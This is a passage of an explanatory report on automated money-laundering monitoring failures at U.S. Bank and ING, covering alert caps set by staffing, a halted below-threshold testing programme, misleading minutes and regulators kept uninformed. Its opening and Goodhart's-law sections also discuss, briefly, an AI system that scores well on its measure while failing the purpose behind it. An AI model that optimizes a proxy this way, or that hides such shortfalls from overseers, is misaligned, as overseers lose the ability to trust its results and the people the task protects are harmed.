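# Automated compliance failures in banking and what they show about proxy optimization

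## How banks monitor transactions and where a measured target can mislead

Money laundering makes criminal proceeds look like lawful income. Much of that money passes through banks, so governments require banks to watch their customers' transactions and report the suspicious ones. Because a large bank handles far more payments than its staff could read, software picks out a small share for analysts to examine. Similar software compares customers and payments with official lists of people and companies under sanctions.

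Regulators and prosecutors have described serious failures in these systems at U.S. Bank and TD Bank in the United States, ING in the Netherlands, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and Metro Bank and Starling Bank in Britain. The software kept running and analysts kept reviewing its alerts, but it failed to flag much of what it should have. Some of the gaps came from decisions to limit the analysts' workload, and others from missing or unrecognised data. The cases also interest people who study artificial intelligence, because an AI system can score well on its measure and still fail at the purpose behind it. Court filings and internal memos record what happened at the banks and when.

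### What the law asks of a bank

American rules are a good starting point because US supervisors publish the manuals their examiners use. The main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks comply with it mainly through two kinds of report, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter in the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor.

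Filing a currency transaction report is almost mechanical, since any cash transaction of more than $10,000 triggers one and the bank has 15 days to file it. Suspicious activity reports require judgement. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on U.S. Bank, which the bank's parent company accepted as true, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. "Has reason to suspect" covers more than actual suspicion, because a bank can hold the relevant facts without anyone having looked at them. Dutch and Australian law provide for similar reports under other names.

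The Act also requires each bank to run a compliance programme. The Department of Justice lists five minimum parts in *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024): internal policies and controls, an officer in charge, staff training, an independent audit function, and continuing customer due diligence, which means finding out who the customers are and how they can be expected to use their accounts. The programme must match the bank's risks, so a bank that moves into a riskier product or attracts riskier customers must adapt its monitoring. The department regards an automated system as necessary for a bank of TD's size.

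The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which writes common standards for US bank examiners, accepts in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* that no bank can in practice detect and report all the illicit transactions that flow through it. A bank also does not have to investigate or prove the underlying crime, which is the job of the police. Examiners look mainly at the bank's process, including its policies, staffing and documented steps from first signal to final decision. If a bank followed an established process and decided not to report, examiners should not challenge the decision unless the failure was significant or came with evidence of bad faith.

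That is a fair way to supervise a duty that rests on judgement. But the law is meant to expose laundering, and most of what examiners can inspect is the banks' systems for doing so.

### One deposit through the system

A hypothetical owner of a small café deposits $9,400 in cash into a business account on each of four days within two weeks. No single deposit exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no currency transaction report. The owner may be splitting up a larger sum to stay under that threshold, a common laundering technique called structuring, or may just run a busy café.

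A teller enters a transaction in the bank's core processing system, the software that keeps the accounts. A data feed then copies the record to the monitoring system. Such feeds can carry deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash machine transactions, and all later monitoring steps depend on them. If the feed leaves out a type of payment, or delivers a record with a blank where a rule expects a value, no alert follows. The people reviewing alerts see nothing wrong, because their queue contains only alerts that were generated. Reconciliation guards against this by checking that every record that should have reached a system did reach it.

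The monitoring system checks the deposit against a set of scenarios, which are rules that raise an alert when transactions meet stated conditions (some banks call them queries). The FFIEC manual gives examples that fit the café. One filter looks for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another adds up smaller cash transactions over a period, for example 15 days, and raises an alert when they reach a substantial sum, such as $30,000. The first three café deposits total $28,200. The fourth brings the total to $37,600, which triggers the second rule. A filter that looked only for daily cash above $10,000 would have missed all four deposits, and the manual warns against that design.

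Some systems compare a customer with a peer group or with the customer's own past rather than with a fixed amount. Comparison with the past can mislead. The manual's example is a check-cashing business that regularly deposits large amounts of currency. Such a business should be withdrawing currency to pay its customers, but software that compares the account only with its own history would not flag the deposits, because they are consistent.

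The $30,000 in the café's scenario is a threshold, the amount or score above which the scenario raises an alert. With a threshold of $40,000, the same deposits would not have raised one. Management chooses the threshold. Changing scenarios or thresholds to alter which alerts the system raises, and how many, is called tuning. Because tuning is easy and important, the FFIEC calls for controls on it. Few people should have access to the settings, and a compliance officer or senior manager should generally approve changes. Management should be able to explain why each threshold suits the bank's risks and should retest it periodically. People independent of the system's owners should check that the system detects what it is meant to, a step called model validation.

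The manual also expects a bank to have enough staff for its risks and its volume of transactions. Together, these expectations imply that the bank's risks should determine the thresholds, the thresholds should determine the number of alerts, and the number of alerts should determine how many analysts the bank needs. But a bank can instead set the thresholds to produce only as many alerts as its current analysts can handle, and the software will run just as smoothly.

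The alert is only a signal that a person should review something. An analyst looks at the account's history and what the bank knows about the customer, and perhaps searches the news. If a street festival ran for those two weeks and the café's takings doubled, the analyst closes the alert as a false positive, meaning one that review shows is not worth reporting. If the café has been shut for renovation since spring, the analyst passes the case to the person or committee with authority to decide whether to report it. The bank records its reasons whichever way the decision goes. Cases also come from tellers, who refer customers who behave oddly, and from grand jury subpoenas, which should prompt the bank to review the accounts they concern.

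If the bank decides to report, it files with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. This period starts when a reviewer has grounds to call the activity suspicious, not when the software raises the alert. The bank therefore doesn't miss a filing deadline by leaving an alert unopened, although it should finish its reviews within a reasonable time. The bank must not let the café owner learn of the report, and it may never find out whether its suspicion was right.

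### Sanctions screening

Banks also carry out sanctions screening, a simpler check that runs alongside this process. Governments publish lists of people, companies and ships that banks must not deal with. In the United States, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, part of the Treasury, keeps the main one. Screening software compares the names of customers and of the parties to a payment with those on the list. Because names may be misspelled, reordered or, if Arabic or Russian, written in Latin letters in different ways, the software scores each pair for similarity and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The bank holds the payment while an analyst compares dates of birth, addresses and other details.

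Screening checks names against an official list, whereas monitoring for laundering has to infer suspicion from patterns. This makes screening easier to test, since a bank can enter names from the list and count how many are matched. A looser matching threshold catches more disguised names but also stops more innocent payments. Like monitoring, screening depends on its inputs, so it will miss a name that is absent from the bank's copy of the list.

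### Precision, recall and the choice of threshold

Precision and recall measure how well a monitoring system works. Precision is the share of alerts that flag reportable activity. Recall is the share of all reportable activity that the system catches.

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{reportable cases flagged}}{\text{all cases flagged}}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{reportable cases flagged}}{\text{all reportable cases}}$$

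Precision and recall have the same numerator but different denominators. False positives lower precision by enlarging its denominator. Missed cases, or false negatives, do the same to recall. These are reportable activity that raised no alert or that nobody reviewed.

An invented example shows how the two ratios can diverge. A bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are reportable. Its software scores every account, and the bank is choosing between two score thresholds.

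| Invented example | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Reportable accounts caught | 700 | 400 |
| False positives | 19,300 | 4,600 |
| Missed cases | 300 | 600 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 8% |
| Recall | 70% | 40% |

In the right-hand column, missed cases double from 300 to 600, although a manager would like the other results. Analysts have a quarter of the work, false positives fall by about three quarters, and an analyst who opens an alert is more than twice as likely to find a real case. Accuracy, the share of all accounts that the system classifies correctly, rises from 98.0% to 99.5%. But accuracy is a poor guide when the target is this rare, because software that flagged nobody would score 99.9%.

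The higher threshold may still be the right choice. The lower one produces 15,000 extra alerts and 300 extra cases, or 50 reviews for each extra case. If a review takes an hour, the bank might catch more by spending those hours on better scenarios. The table also assumes that analysts judge every alert correctly. If the workload of 20,000 alerts led them to wrongly close half of the 700 good ones, the bank would report 350 accounts, fewer than the 400 it would report under the higher threshold. A bank can therefore detect more with fewer alerts, but it can only make that argument honestly if it has some idea of how many cases the higher threshold misses, which these measurements don't show.

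With the high threshold in place, the bank reviews 5,000 accounts and finds 400 of them reportable. That gives it precision straight away. For recall it would need the number of reportable accounts among the 995,000 that nobody opened, and the reviews contain no information about them. If there are none, recall is 100%. If there are 600, it is 40%, and if there are 3,600, it is 10%. Exactly the same 5,000 files fit all three. Only an invented example can state recall outright, because its inventor knows the answer in advance. (Machine learning researchers call records of this kind, with outcomes only for the cases someone chose to examine, selective labels.)

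So the bank has to check accounts that raised no alert. Reportable accounts are too rare among these for a random sample to work well. At 600 in 995,000, a sample of 1,000 accounts would contain fewer than one on average, and more often than not it would contain none. A bank, especially one that wanted reassurance, could read that as a clean result. Sampling just under the threshold works much better. The 15,000 accounts between the two thresholds include 300 reportable ones, or 2%, so a sample of 1,000 would find about 20. This is called below-threshold testing, and it can show that a threshold is too high. It cannot measure recall, because another 300 reportable accounts are scattered among the 980,000 below that range. A look-back review, which re-examines old transactions, can give a fuller count, but by then the money has usually been moved.

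Precision also depends on the reviewers. In practice, "reportable" means that the bank decided to report, and the FFIEC calls that decision "an inherently subjective judgment". If a bank filed reports on weaker suspicions, its measured precision would rise with no change in what its software detects.

The missing number also matters for American policy. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programmes on their effectiveness against illicit finance "rather than mere technical compliance". Under that proposal, once a bank had properly established its programme, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in carrying it out. The Federal Reserve followed in July with a matching proposal, under which supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering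 Quarterly* (2026). In November FinCEN also proposed revising the customer due diligence rules, and the FDIC (2026) welcomed the change as a way for banks to focus on the greatest threats. The aim of these proposals is hard to fault, but the natural measure of effectiveness would be something like recall. A bank that must demonstrate effectiveness will instead use the figures it has, such as precision, reports filed or alerts cleared on time.

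### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about relying on such figures comes from central banking. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an adviser in 1968, and the Bank soon asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recounts that he and Andrew Crockett found that the amount of money people and firms held had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, since if the relation held, it could control money growth by moving interest rates alone.

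The new system began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (cash plus most bank deposits) grew far faster than the relation predicted. The relation had failed, Goodhart writes, "within a couple of years of being estimated". Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart gives more weight to the change of rules. Banks now competed hard for deposits and offered such improved interest rates that a well-placed borrower could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money in a bank. This increased broad money but indicated little about spending. The relation for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not preferred, stayed stable.

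Other countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that almost everywhere, the relation that broke down worst was the one for whichever measure the central bank had picked as its main indicator. Goodhart (1984) calls the British experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper he took to a conference in Sydney in 1975. For the same conference, he put the observation into what he later described as a jocular footnote: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

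The best-known version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the inspection of British universities. She complained that audit had acquired "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". She also noticed that the auditors examined the institution's provision for students' education more than the education itself. Bank examiners are in much the same position when they assess a bank's detection process.

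Goodhart's sentence is about a statistical relation that held until someone tried to use it for control, and in the British episode it could fail without anyone trying to deceive the Bank of England. Strathern was writing about people who know they will be judged by a number. A first-person text by Goodhart, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), connects the two ideas. The people under control have a reason to adjust their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities who set the target have a reason to show that it has been met, so they may ignore manipulation they notice in order to claim success. In a bank, managers set targets for the monitoring staff and answer to supervisors for the results, so the same manager can have both incentives.

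### Proxies, optimizers and the question for the six banks

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal that matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses *G* for the goal, *M* for the proxy metric and ξ for the discrepancy between them. In the invented example, *G* could be the number of reportable accounts caught and *M* the precision of the alerts. Moving to the higher threshold raises *M* from 3.5% to 8% and lowers *G* from 700 to 400. Proxy optimization means improving a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal or that damage it.

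The proxy may have been a reasonable choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, points out that a target is usually correlated with what people want at first, sometimes highly. Suppose, for example, that the bank left the threshold unchanged and wrote better scenarios, which flagged 10,000 accounts and caught 800 reportable ones. Precision would again be 8%, but recall would be 80%, double the recall at the higher threshold. A manager who sees only the 8% cannot tell whether the bank raised the threshold or improved its scenarios. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that over-optimizing a measure may be useless for the goal or may harm it, depending on how often the discrepancy between the measure and the goal takes extreme values.

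Some person or system has to optimize for the measured target. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), an AI safety paper, strictly defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer in that case is the person who considered various designs and picked one that worked.

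A set of fixed monitoring rules, like a bottle cap, is not an optimizer in this sense. It applies conditions to transactions without aiming for any particular number of alerts. The people who meet to compare thresholds and choose one do the searching. For a bank, it is more useful to define an optimizer broadly, as whatever selects among options to improve a measure, whether that is a training algorithm, a model, a team or an organisation. This broader definition can mislead, because organisations contain people who want different things, and a bank may drift into a bad setting that no one selected. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, and that its outward behaviour does not settle the matter. The same caution applies to a bank, though its internal workings leave minutes, memos and emails that a court can read.

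Outward behaviour is also a poor guide here because a technical fault can have the same effect on recall as someone choosing a setting that improves a measure. Suppose the invented bank keeps its low threshold, but a fault in the data feed drops three accounts in seven at random. Alerts fall from 20,000 to about 11,400, and the system catches about 400 reportable accounts instead of 700. Recall is 40%, the same as under the higher threshold, so criminals benefit equally in both cases. Precision stays at 3.5%, so a manager who watches precision sees nothing unusual.

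The remedies differ too. A leak calls for reconciliation and repair, but a setting that people chose because it made their figures look better will come back after any repair unless the figures or the incentives change. To tell them apart, it helps to know who made the decision, which measure it improved, and what those people had been told about missed cases. A fault that began by accident becomes a choice once someone who knows about it leaves it alone to avoid the extra alerts. The question for each of the six banks is therefore when people improved a measure in a way that weakened detection, and when a system broke by accident.

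## U.S. Bank: alert quotas set by staffing

U.S. Bank is the fifth-largest bank in the United States, and for about a decade it capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software. In February 2018 its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, admitted that the bank had based the caps on staffing levels. It did so in an agreement with federal prosecutors in Manhattan, who filed two felony charges and deferred them for two years. The fullest account is the statement of facts attached to that agreement. U.S. Bancorp promised not to contradict the statement, so no court has tested it at trial. The statement identifies the officers involved by job title and doesn't include their side. Still, it quotes many of their memos and emails, which are harder to dispute than a prosecutor's summary.

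### Two tools and their limits

The bank began using SearchSpace, a commercial monitoring product, in April 2004. The trade-press article *Wells Fargo to use AI to combat op risk* describes software from the same vendor as using artificial intelligence to monitor every transaction. A tool called Security Blanket scored each transaction once a month for how unusual it was for that customer. It then added up the scores for each account or customer and raised alerts on the highest totals, according to the *Complaint* (2018) in a civil suit that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York filed alongside the criminal case. From 2005 the bank also ran scenarios, which it called queries, but it had only 22 of them.

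On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The software ranks customers by score and issues alerts from the top until it reaches that number, so a customer with a high score may escape review just because others scored higher that month. With a score threshold, the number of alerts would instead rise when more customers behaved oddly.

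An alert quota excludes more customers as a bank grows. Suppose a bank with a quota of 500 merges with another bank of the same size and customer mix. About 1,000 customers now score as high as the old 500 did, and half of them drop out of the queue even though their behaviour hasn't changed. With a fixed score threshold, the bank would have had 1,000 alerts, and managers would have seen that they needed more staff.

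U.S. Bank lowered the quota from 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank grew. A "tuning committee" made these decisions and kept no minutes of its Security Blanket meetings. Project memoranda usually gave the reason that investigators' time was better spent on the queries because they were more likely to find suspicious activity.

Some evidence supports that reasoning. A consultant later estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more suspicious activity reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the quota at 1,000 rather than cutting it to 500. If the lower quota applied for all 33 months, keeping the higher one would have meant reviewing about 16,500 more alerts, or about 29 for each additional report. A bank with better leads could reasonably have spent that time on them.

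But U.S. Bank also capped the better leads by setting numerical limits on the six queries that typically produced the most alerts. The minutes of the query meetings recorded no reason for the limits. The bank's own tests kept finding reportable activity just beyond them, so the excluded alerts were not all false alarms.

For several queries on wire transfers, the bank used a "triage" process to choose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the wire activity of more than 57,000 customers triggered alerts, though the list may have contained duplicates. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them. Queries that flag so many customers in a month are probably too loose, and most of the alerts may have been false positives, but the bank reviewed too few to know. It had no written procedure for the triage until its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked about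 it in April 2014.

U.S. Bank also blocked its queries from raising another alert on an account for 90 days after the last one, however suspicious the new activity looked. A rule like this can keep investigators from reopening a file they have just closed on an innocent customer. But the bank applied it even when the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report, so it also shielded some customers the bank had just reported. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a review of three queries, which found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The civil complaint puts the figure for the same three queries at "as many as 6,000" for 2013 alone. Both figures cover only three of the 22 queries.

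### Too few investigators

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32. It paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired them away. According to the Department of Justice, internal documents as early as 2005 described the alert limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" and listed this as a risk for the bank.

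In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer asked his superior, the chief compliance officer, for a meeting about hiring. He projected 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007, 123% more inquiries from law enforcement and 160% more closure recommendations, with only 15.6% more staff. He wrote that his people were "stretched dangerously thin" and that the number of alerts they worked on would have to go up. He got no reply and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

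The number of reports filed rose by almost half in two years, which on its own would have suggested that the programme was improving. The consultant believed that the reduced Security Blanket quota kept the bank from filing hundreds more during that period.

The staff shortage also limited other kinds of monitoring. In July 2010 employees proposed a database of subpoenas and other legal demands, partly because the OCC expected banks to review the accounts of customers named in grand jury subpoenas. They estimated it would generate 340 alerts a month. The anti-money-laundering officer replied that this was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them". The bank shelved the plan, along with a narrower version that covered only grand jury subpoenas.

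The bank kept alerts in line with staffing, so it could continue to employ about 30 investigators. Even so, by January 2013 the backlog of alerts had grown significantly since November, and employees complained that they couldn't get job offers approved.

In the press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018), prosecutors accused the bank of running the programme "on the cheap" and of using the caps to "create the appearance that the program was operating properly". The memos from 2009 and 2010 support the first accusation better than the second, because they show that a manager knew the limits were too tight and failed to get the money to loosen them. The clearest evidence of concern for appearances is what the bank did with its test results.

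### Testing below the threshold

From at least 2007, the bank used below-threshold testing to check whether its caps on queries made it miss suspicious activity. Each month staff took a small sample of cases that had fallen just short of an alert, by less than 10% according to the 2009 memo. Investigators reviewed these cases, and the bank calculated the share that led to a suspicious activity report. In 2014 a consultant the bank hired ran similar tests on cases the caps had excluded.

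| Who tested, and when | Cases reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, as of October 2009 | 47 cases | 17 reports (36%) |
| Bank, year to November 2011 | Samples from four queries | 30% to 80% led to reports |
| Consultant, on query alerts from 2013 | 68 accounts | 26 productive or potentially productive (38%) |
| Consultant, on Security Blanket alerts | 97 accounts | 21 productive or potentially productive (22%) |

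The 2009 memo reports "a SAR filing percentage of 26%", where SAR stands for suspicious activity report. But 17 reports from 47 cases is about 36%. The officer either miscalculated or got one of the counts wrong (12 reports from 47 cases would make 26%). If his counts were right, he understated his case for more staff. The 26% figure also appears in the copy of the statement that U.S. Bancorp filed with the securities regulator.

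The consultant used a looser standard than the bank, which counted only the cases it reported. The consultant counted an account as productive or potentially productive if it could find no reasonable explanation for the account's activity. All of the samples with a stated size were small, but the results for the queries are so high that sampling error hardly matters for the bank's decision. At a rate of 80%, four out of five additional reviews would have produced a report. A bank that wants to use its investigators well can keep lowering a threshold until the extra alerts are no longer worth the time, and U.S. Bank was far from that point.

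Like any below-threshold test, these could not show everything the caps missed, and the reporting rate probably falls further below the limits.

Members of the tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The employee who managed SearchSpace and ran the tests also prepared the committee's minutes. He explained the decision there by writing that a "majority" of the customers whose activity had proved reportable would eventually move above the threshold, where investigators would review them as part of their normal work.

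Some launderers do increase their activity over time, and catching a case three months late is better than never catching it. But the colleague who came up with the argument had told the employee that it rested on "a small sample size", in which fewer than half of the customers had moved above the threshold. He wrote that he believed "we can argue" that "at least some" customers would cross over. The argument also didn't address the delay.

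The Department of Justice calls the explanation a pretext. According to the agreed statement, the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept showing high reporting rates that it lacked the resources to address. The employee deliberately left that reason out of the minutes, partly because he knew the OCC could ask for them and would disapprove, and partly to protect himself and his supervisor. The caps on the queries stayed in place after April 2012, but the bank no longer regularly measured what they were missing.

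### A threshold that reproduced the quota

A new anti-money-laundering officer joined the bank in July 2012 and soon ordered an end to the quota on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit in the software's settings with fixed score thresholds, chosen to reproduce the old limit of 500 alerts a month.

The statement doesn't describe how the bank calculated the thresholds, but it could easily have taken the score of the customer ranked 500th in a typical month and made that the threshold. For that month, the old and new settings would flag the same people.

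The change to a fixed score let the number of alerts vary, and it ranged from 380 to 610 a month. Alerts could now increase if unusual activity did, which the quota had prevented. But the starting level still came from the old workload. The bank kept the same thresholds from month to month and did no further tuning based on risk. It also kept the caps on queries until 2014, although queries generally produced more reports.

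This looked much more like what supervisors want. An examiner who opened the settings would have found a score above which every customer raised an alert, just as in a bank that had set its threshold according to risk. The examiner could have discovered that U.S. Bank had chosen its threshold differently by asking for the analysis behind it, or by noticing that the monthly total had stayed close to 500 after the bank supposedly abolished the limit. The new officer's staff had stopped using the method he banned but kept the number of alerts roughly the same. Nothing in the statement suggests that they did this to deceive him, and they may have had no one to review more alerts.

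### Validation and the regulator

Model validation should have exposed these problems. In 2008 the OCC found that the bank had not validated SearchSpace in line with OCC guidance. The bank then validated it, but in 2010 the OCC found that the validator was not independent, because his main duties concerned SearchSpace. The OCC recommended an independent validation.

For about the next three years, the SearchSpace manager wrote his own validation documents and asked a colleague to sign them. The colleague read them and confirmed that they made sense and that he believed they were accurate. The manager assured him that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The manager wrote that a regulator would probably force the bank to hire outside auditors at some point, but that this would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars. "Until we are forced to go there",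 he told his colleague, "you are sufficient." The bank told the OCC that it was putting off an independent validation because it planned to replace the software, which it did in 2014.

The OCC had some information about the caps. Its examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the agency documents that showed monthly targets for Security Blanket alerts, the number of query alerts it was working on, and results of the below-threshold tests. A determined reader could have inferred much from these documents. But the officials failed to disclose that the limits depended on resources, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts. Compliance employees generally volunteered nothing to regulators, largely on the chief compliance officer's instructions.

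The same officer also misled colleagues inside the bank. By 2012 he had moved to a higher post but still oversaw the programme. When the new anti-money-laundering officer and a new compliance chief arrived that year, he discouraged them from lifting or disclosing the caps, and said the OCC knew all about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. In 2013 he edited a presentation they had drafted for the chief executive, which warned of "manipulation of system output through use of alert caps". He removed the references to caps and added good news about the programme. The former anti-money-laundering officer, who had written the 2009 memo, told another senior manager that same year that the programme was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

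In February 2014, the OCC assigned a new examiner who had previously worked at the bank. The examiner found evidence that the bank was restricting alerts and began asking questions. For several months, some staff who knew about the practice did not answer fully. The new anti-money-laundering officer then told the bank's new chief risk officer that the OCC had never known about the practice, contrary to what he had been led to believe. In June, the chief risk officer brought in outside lawyers, who reported to the OCC in November.

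### What the bank had missed

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2015) required U.S. Bank to set its thresholds by statistically valid methods, employ enough people to investigate the alerts, and review old transactions. The bank neither admitted nor denied the order's findings. The reviews produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports, covering transactions worth about $719 million. Roughly one alert in 11 led to a report, a far lower rate than in the below-threshold tests, although the reviews also covered other gaps in the monitoring.

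FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppression of alerts. This total combines two reviews. One covered several six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014, when the bank still had caps, and led to 987 reports on more than $220 million. The other covered queries between September 2015 and February 2016, after the caps had ended, and led to 541 reports. The civil complaint lists only the 987 reports under the limits on Security Blanket and queries. That 987 is the safer figure for the effect of the caps, but it is a minimum because nobody re-examined most of the years in which the caps applied.

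Another 431 late reports concerned Western Union money transfers. From May 2009 the bank let non-customers send and receive these transfers at its branches. Missing data kept SearchSpace from monitoring them, a gap officers knew about from the start. In 2012 the branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Branch employees filled out forms about transfers that worried them, but the anti-money-laundering department didn't begin to investigate these until June 2013. The remaining 162 late reports concerned high-risk customers and cash services.

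### The penalties

U.S. Bancorp paid $613 million in all: $453 million to the prosecutors, $75 million to the OCC, $70 million to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve (U.S. Bancorp, *Form 8-K*, 2018). FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but agreed to count part of the payment to the prosecutors towards it. The Federal Reserve Board (2018) also ordered the company to make sure its staff gave regulators timely and complete information.

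The second criminal charge concerned Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal payday lending business and moved most of its more than $2 billion in revenue through the bank. Under the agreement with the prosecutors, their share of the total represents funds that Tucker moved through his accounts, so not all of the sum was a fine for capping alerts.

In April 2011 the software did raise an alert about cash withdrawals from an account associated with Tucker's brother, and an analyst sent the branch a list of questions. An employee there was reluctant to contact the customer because of "the valuable relationship". With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without waiting for an answer or filing a report. Later that year, after news reports about Tucker's past, an investigator at the bank described him as "quite the slippery individual". The bank filed its first report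 on his accounts in November 2013, after prosecutors served it with a subpoena.

FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the system inadequate, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff. The OCC had warned the bank several times, and FinCEN had already taken public action against other banks for the same practice. FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said the agency welcomed new tools against money laundering but "technology must be used properly".

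The OCC lifted its order in late November 2018 (Arkansas Online, *Agency ends U.S. Bancorp scrutiny*). By the February 2018 settlement, the bank had replaced SearchSpace and spent more than $200 million on improvements. It had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts, compared with 32 investigators in 2012.

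## ING Netherlands: daily limits on alerts

ING's Dutch business also limited its alerts to what its staff could handle, but it set daily limits, which were as low as three alerts for several kinds of suspicious activity. ING is an international bank based in Amsterdam. In 2017 its Dutch business had almost 9 million account holders and processed about 340 million payments a month. Investigators in separate corruption and money laundering cases found that their suspects held accounts there. In February 2016 the FIOD, the Dutch fiscal investigation service, opened a criminal investigation into the bank itself.

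The fullest account is the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation Houston* (2018), a statement of facts and conclusions covering 2010 to 2016. It contains far less about individual decisions than the American filings on U.S. Bank. It names no officers and quotes only two internal documents about the monitoring. ING settled, so no court tested the account, but the Prosecution Service made its factual section an integral part of the settlement agreement.

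Dutch law requires a bank to report "unusual" transactions to the country's Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates them and decides whether to call them suspicious. The law leaves each bank to design its own monitoring.

### Topping

ING's monitoring software checked transactions after they had gone through. The bank set a daily maximum for certain categories of alert, and once the system reached that number, it stopped monitoring for that category until the next day. The bank called this "capping" or "topping". A limit of three alerts a day allows about 1,100 a year. By 2017, the bank was handling about 11 million payments a day.

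According to the prosecutors, the maximum depended largely on how many people ING had available to review alerts. An internal recommendation was to set parameters to "top off the (over)abundance of alerts and thus reduce the ...". A comment on it reads "is being done already". The recommendation and the comment are the best evidence that ING deliberately set the limits to save work.

U.S. Bank's main quota was monthly. A daily limit is worse at the same total, because suspicious activity doesn't arrive evenly. Suppose a category has twelve strong cases on Monday and none on Tuesday. With a limit of three, employees see three of the twelve on Monday and three weak cases on Tuesday. A monthly quota of about 90 could have let all twelve through. (This assumes that the nine excluded cases don't return to the queue on Tuesday. The prosecutors mention no such arrangement.)

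### A ranking that ignored size

The queue had so few places that an account's rank almost entirely determined whether it got one. ING's system ranked accounts by the percentage change in their activity from their own past levels, and ignored the absolute size of the transactions.

The prosecutors illustrate this with two accounts. One usually has transactions of €100 and then has one of €10,000, 100 times as much. The other usually has transactions of €1 million and then has one of €99 million, 99 times as much. The first account ranks higher, although the increase on the second is almost 10,000 times as large in euros. Adding two invented accounts shows the effect of a limit of three alerts.

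| Account | Usual amount | New amount | Multiple | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student sells a car (invented) | €50 | €7,500 | 150 | €7,450 |
| Pensioner receives a legacy (invented) | €200 | €24,000 | 120 | €23,800 |
| Prosecutors' first account | €100 | €10,000 | 100 | €9,900 |
| Prosecutors' second account | €1 million | €99 million | 99 | €98 million |

The first three accounts fill the day's queue, and nobody looks at the €99 million.

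A bank could reasonably use multiples, because if it ranked accounts only by size, its largest corporate customers would fill the queue every day and a small shop that suddenly began to launder money would never reach the top. But multiples favor quiet accounts. When the usual amount is tiny, one harmless windfall can be a large multiple of it, so these accounts crowd the top of the list. A customer who usually moves €1 million at a time would have to move more than €100 million to rank above the prosecutors' first account.

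A higher limit would have made this bias fairly harmless, since employees would have worked far enough down the list to reach the second account. A limit of three selects only the most extreme multiples, which are the least reliable guides to risk. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, the result depends on how often a measure departs from its goal by an extreme amount, and dividing by very small numbers easily produces such departures.

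Prosecutors complained that ING never checked the results, for example by sampling, or adjusted the settings accordingly. A sample of the excluded accounts would soon have revealed some very large transactions, and the bank could then have reserved a few places in the queue for them.

In 2007 and 2011 a subsidiary of the telecommunications company Vimpelcom paid $55 million in bribes from its ING account to a company linked to the daughter of Uzbekistan's then president. None of the payments raised an alert. ING reported them in April 2015, after a journalist asked about them, although public sources had connected the recipient with corruption since 2012. The prosecutors don't establish whether the ranking, the daily limit or something else prevented alerts.

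### Accounts instead of customers

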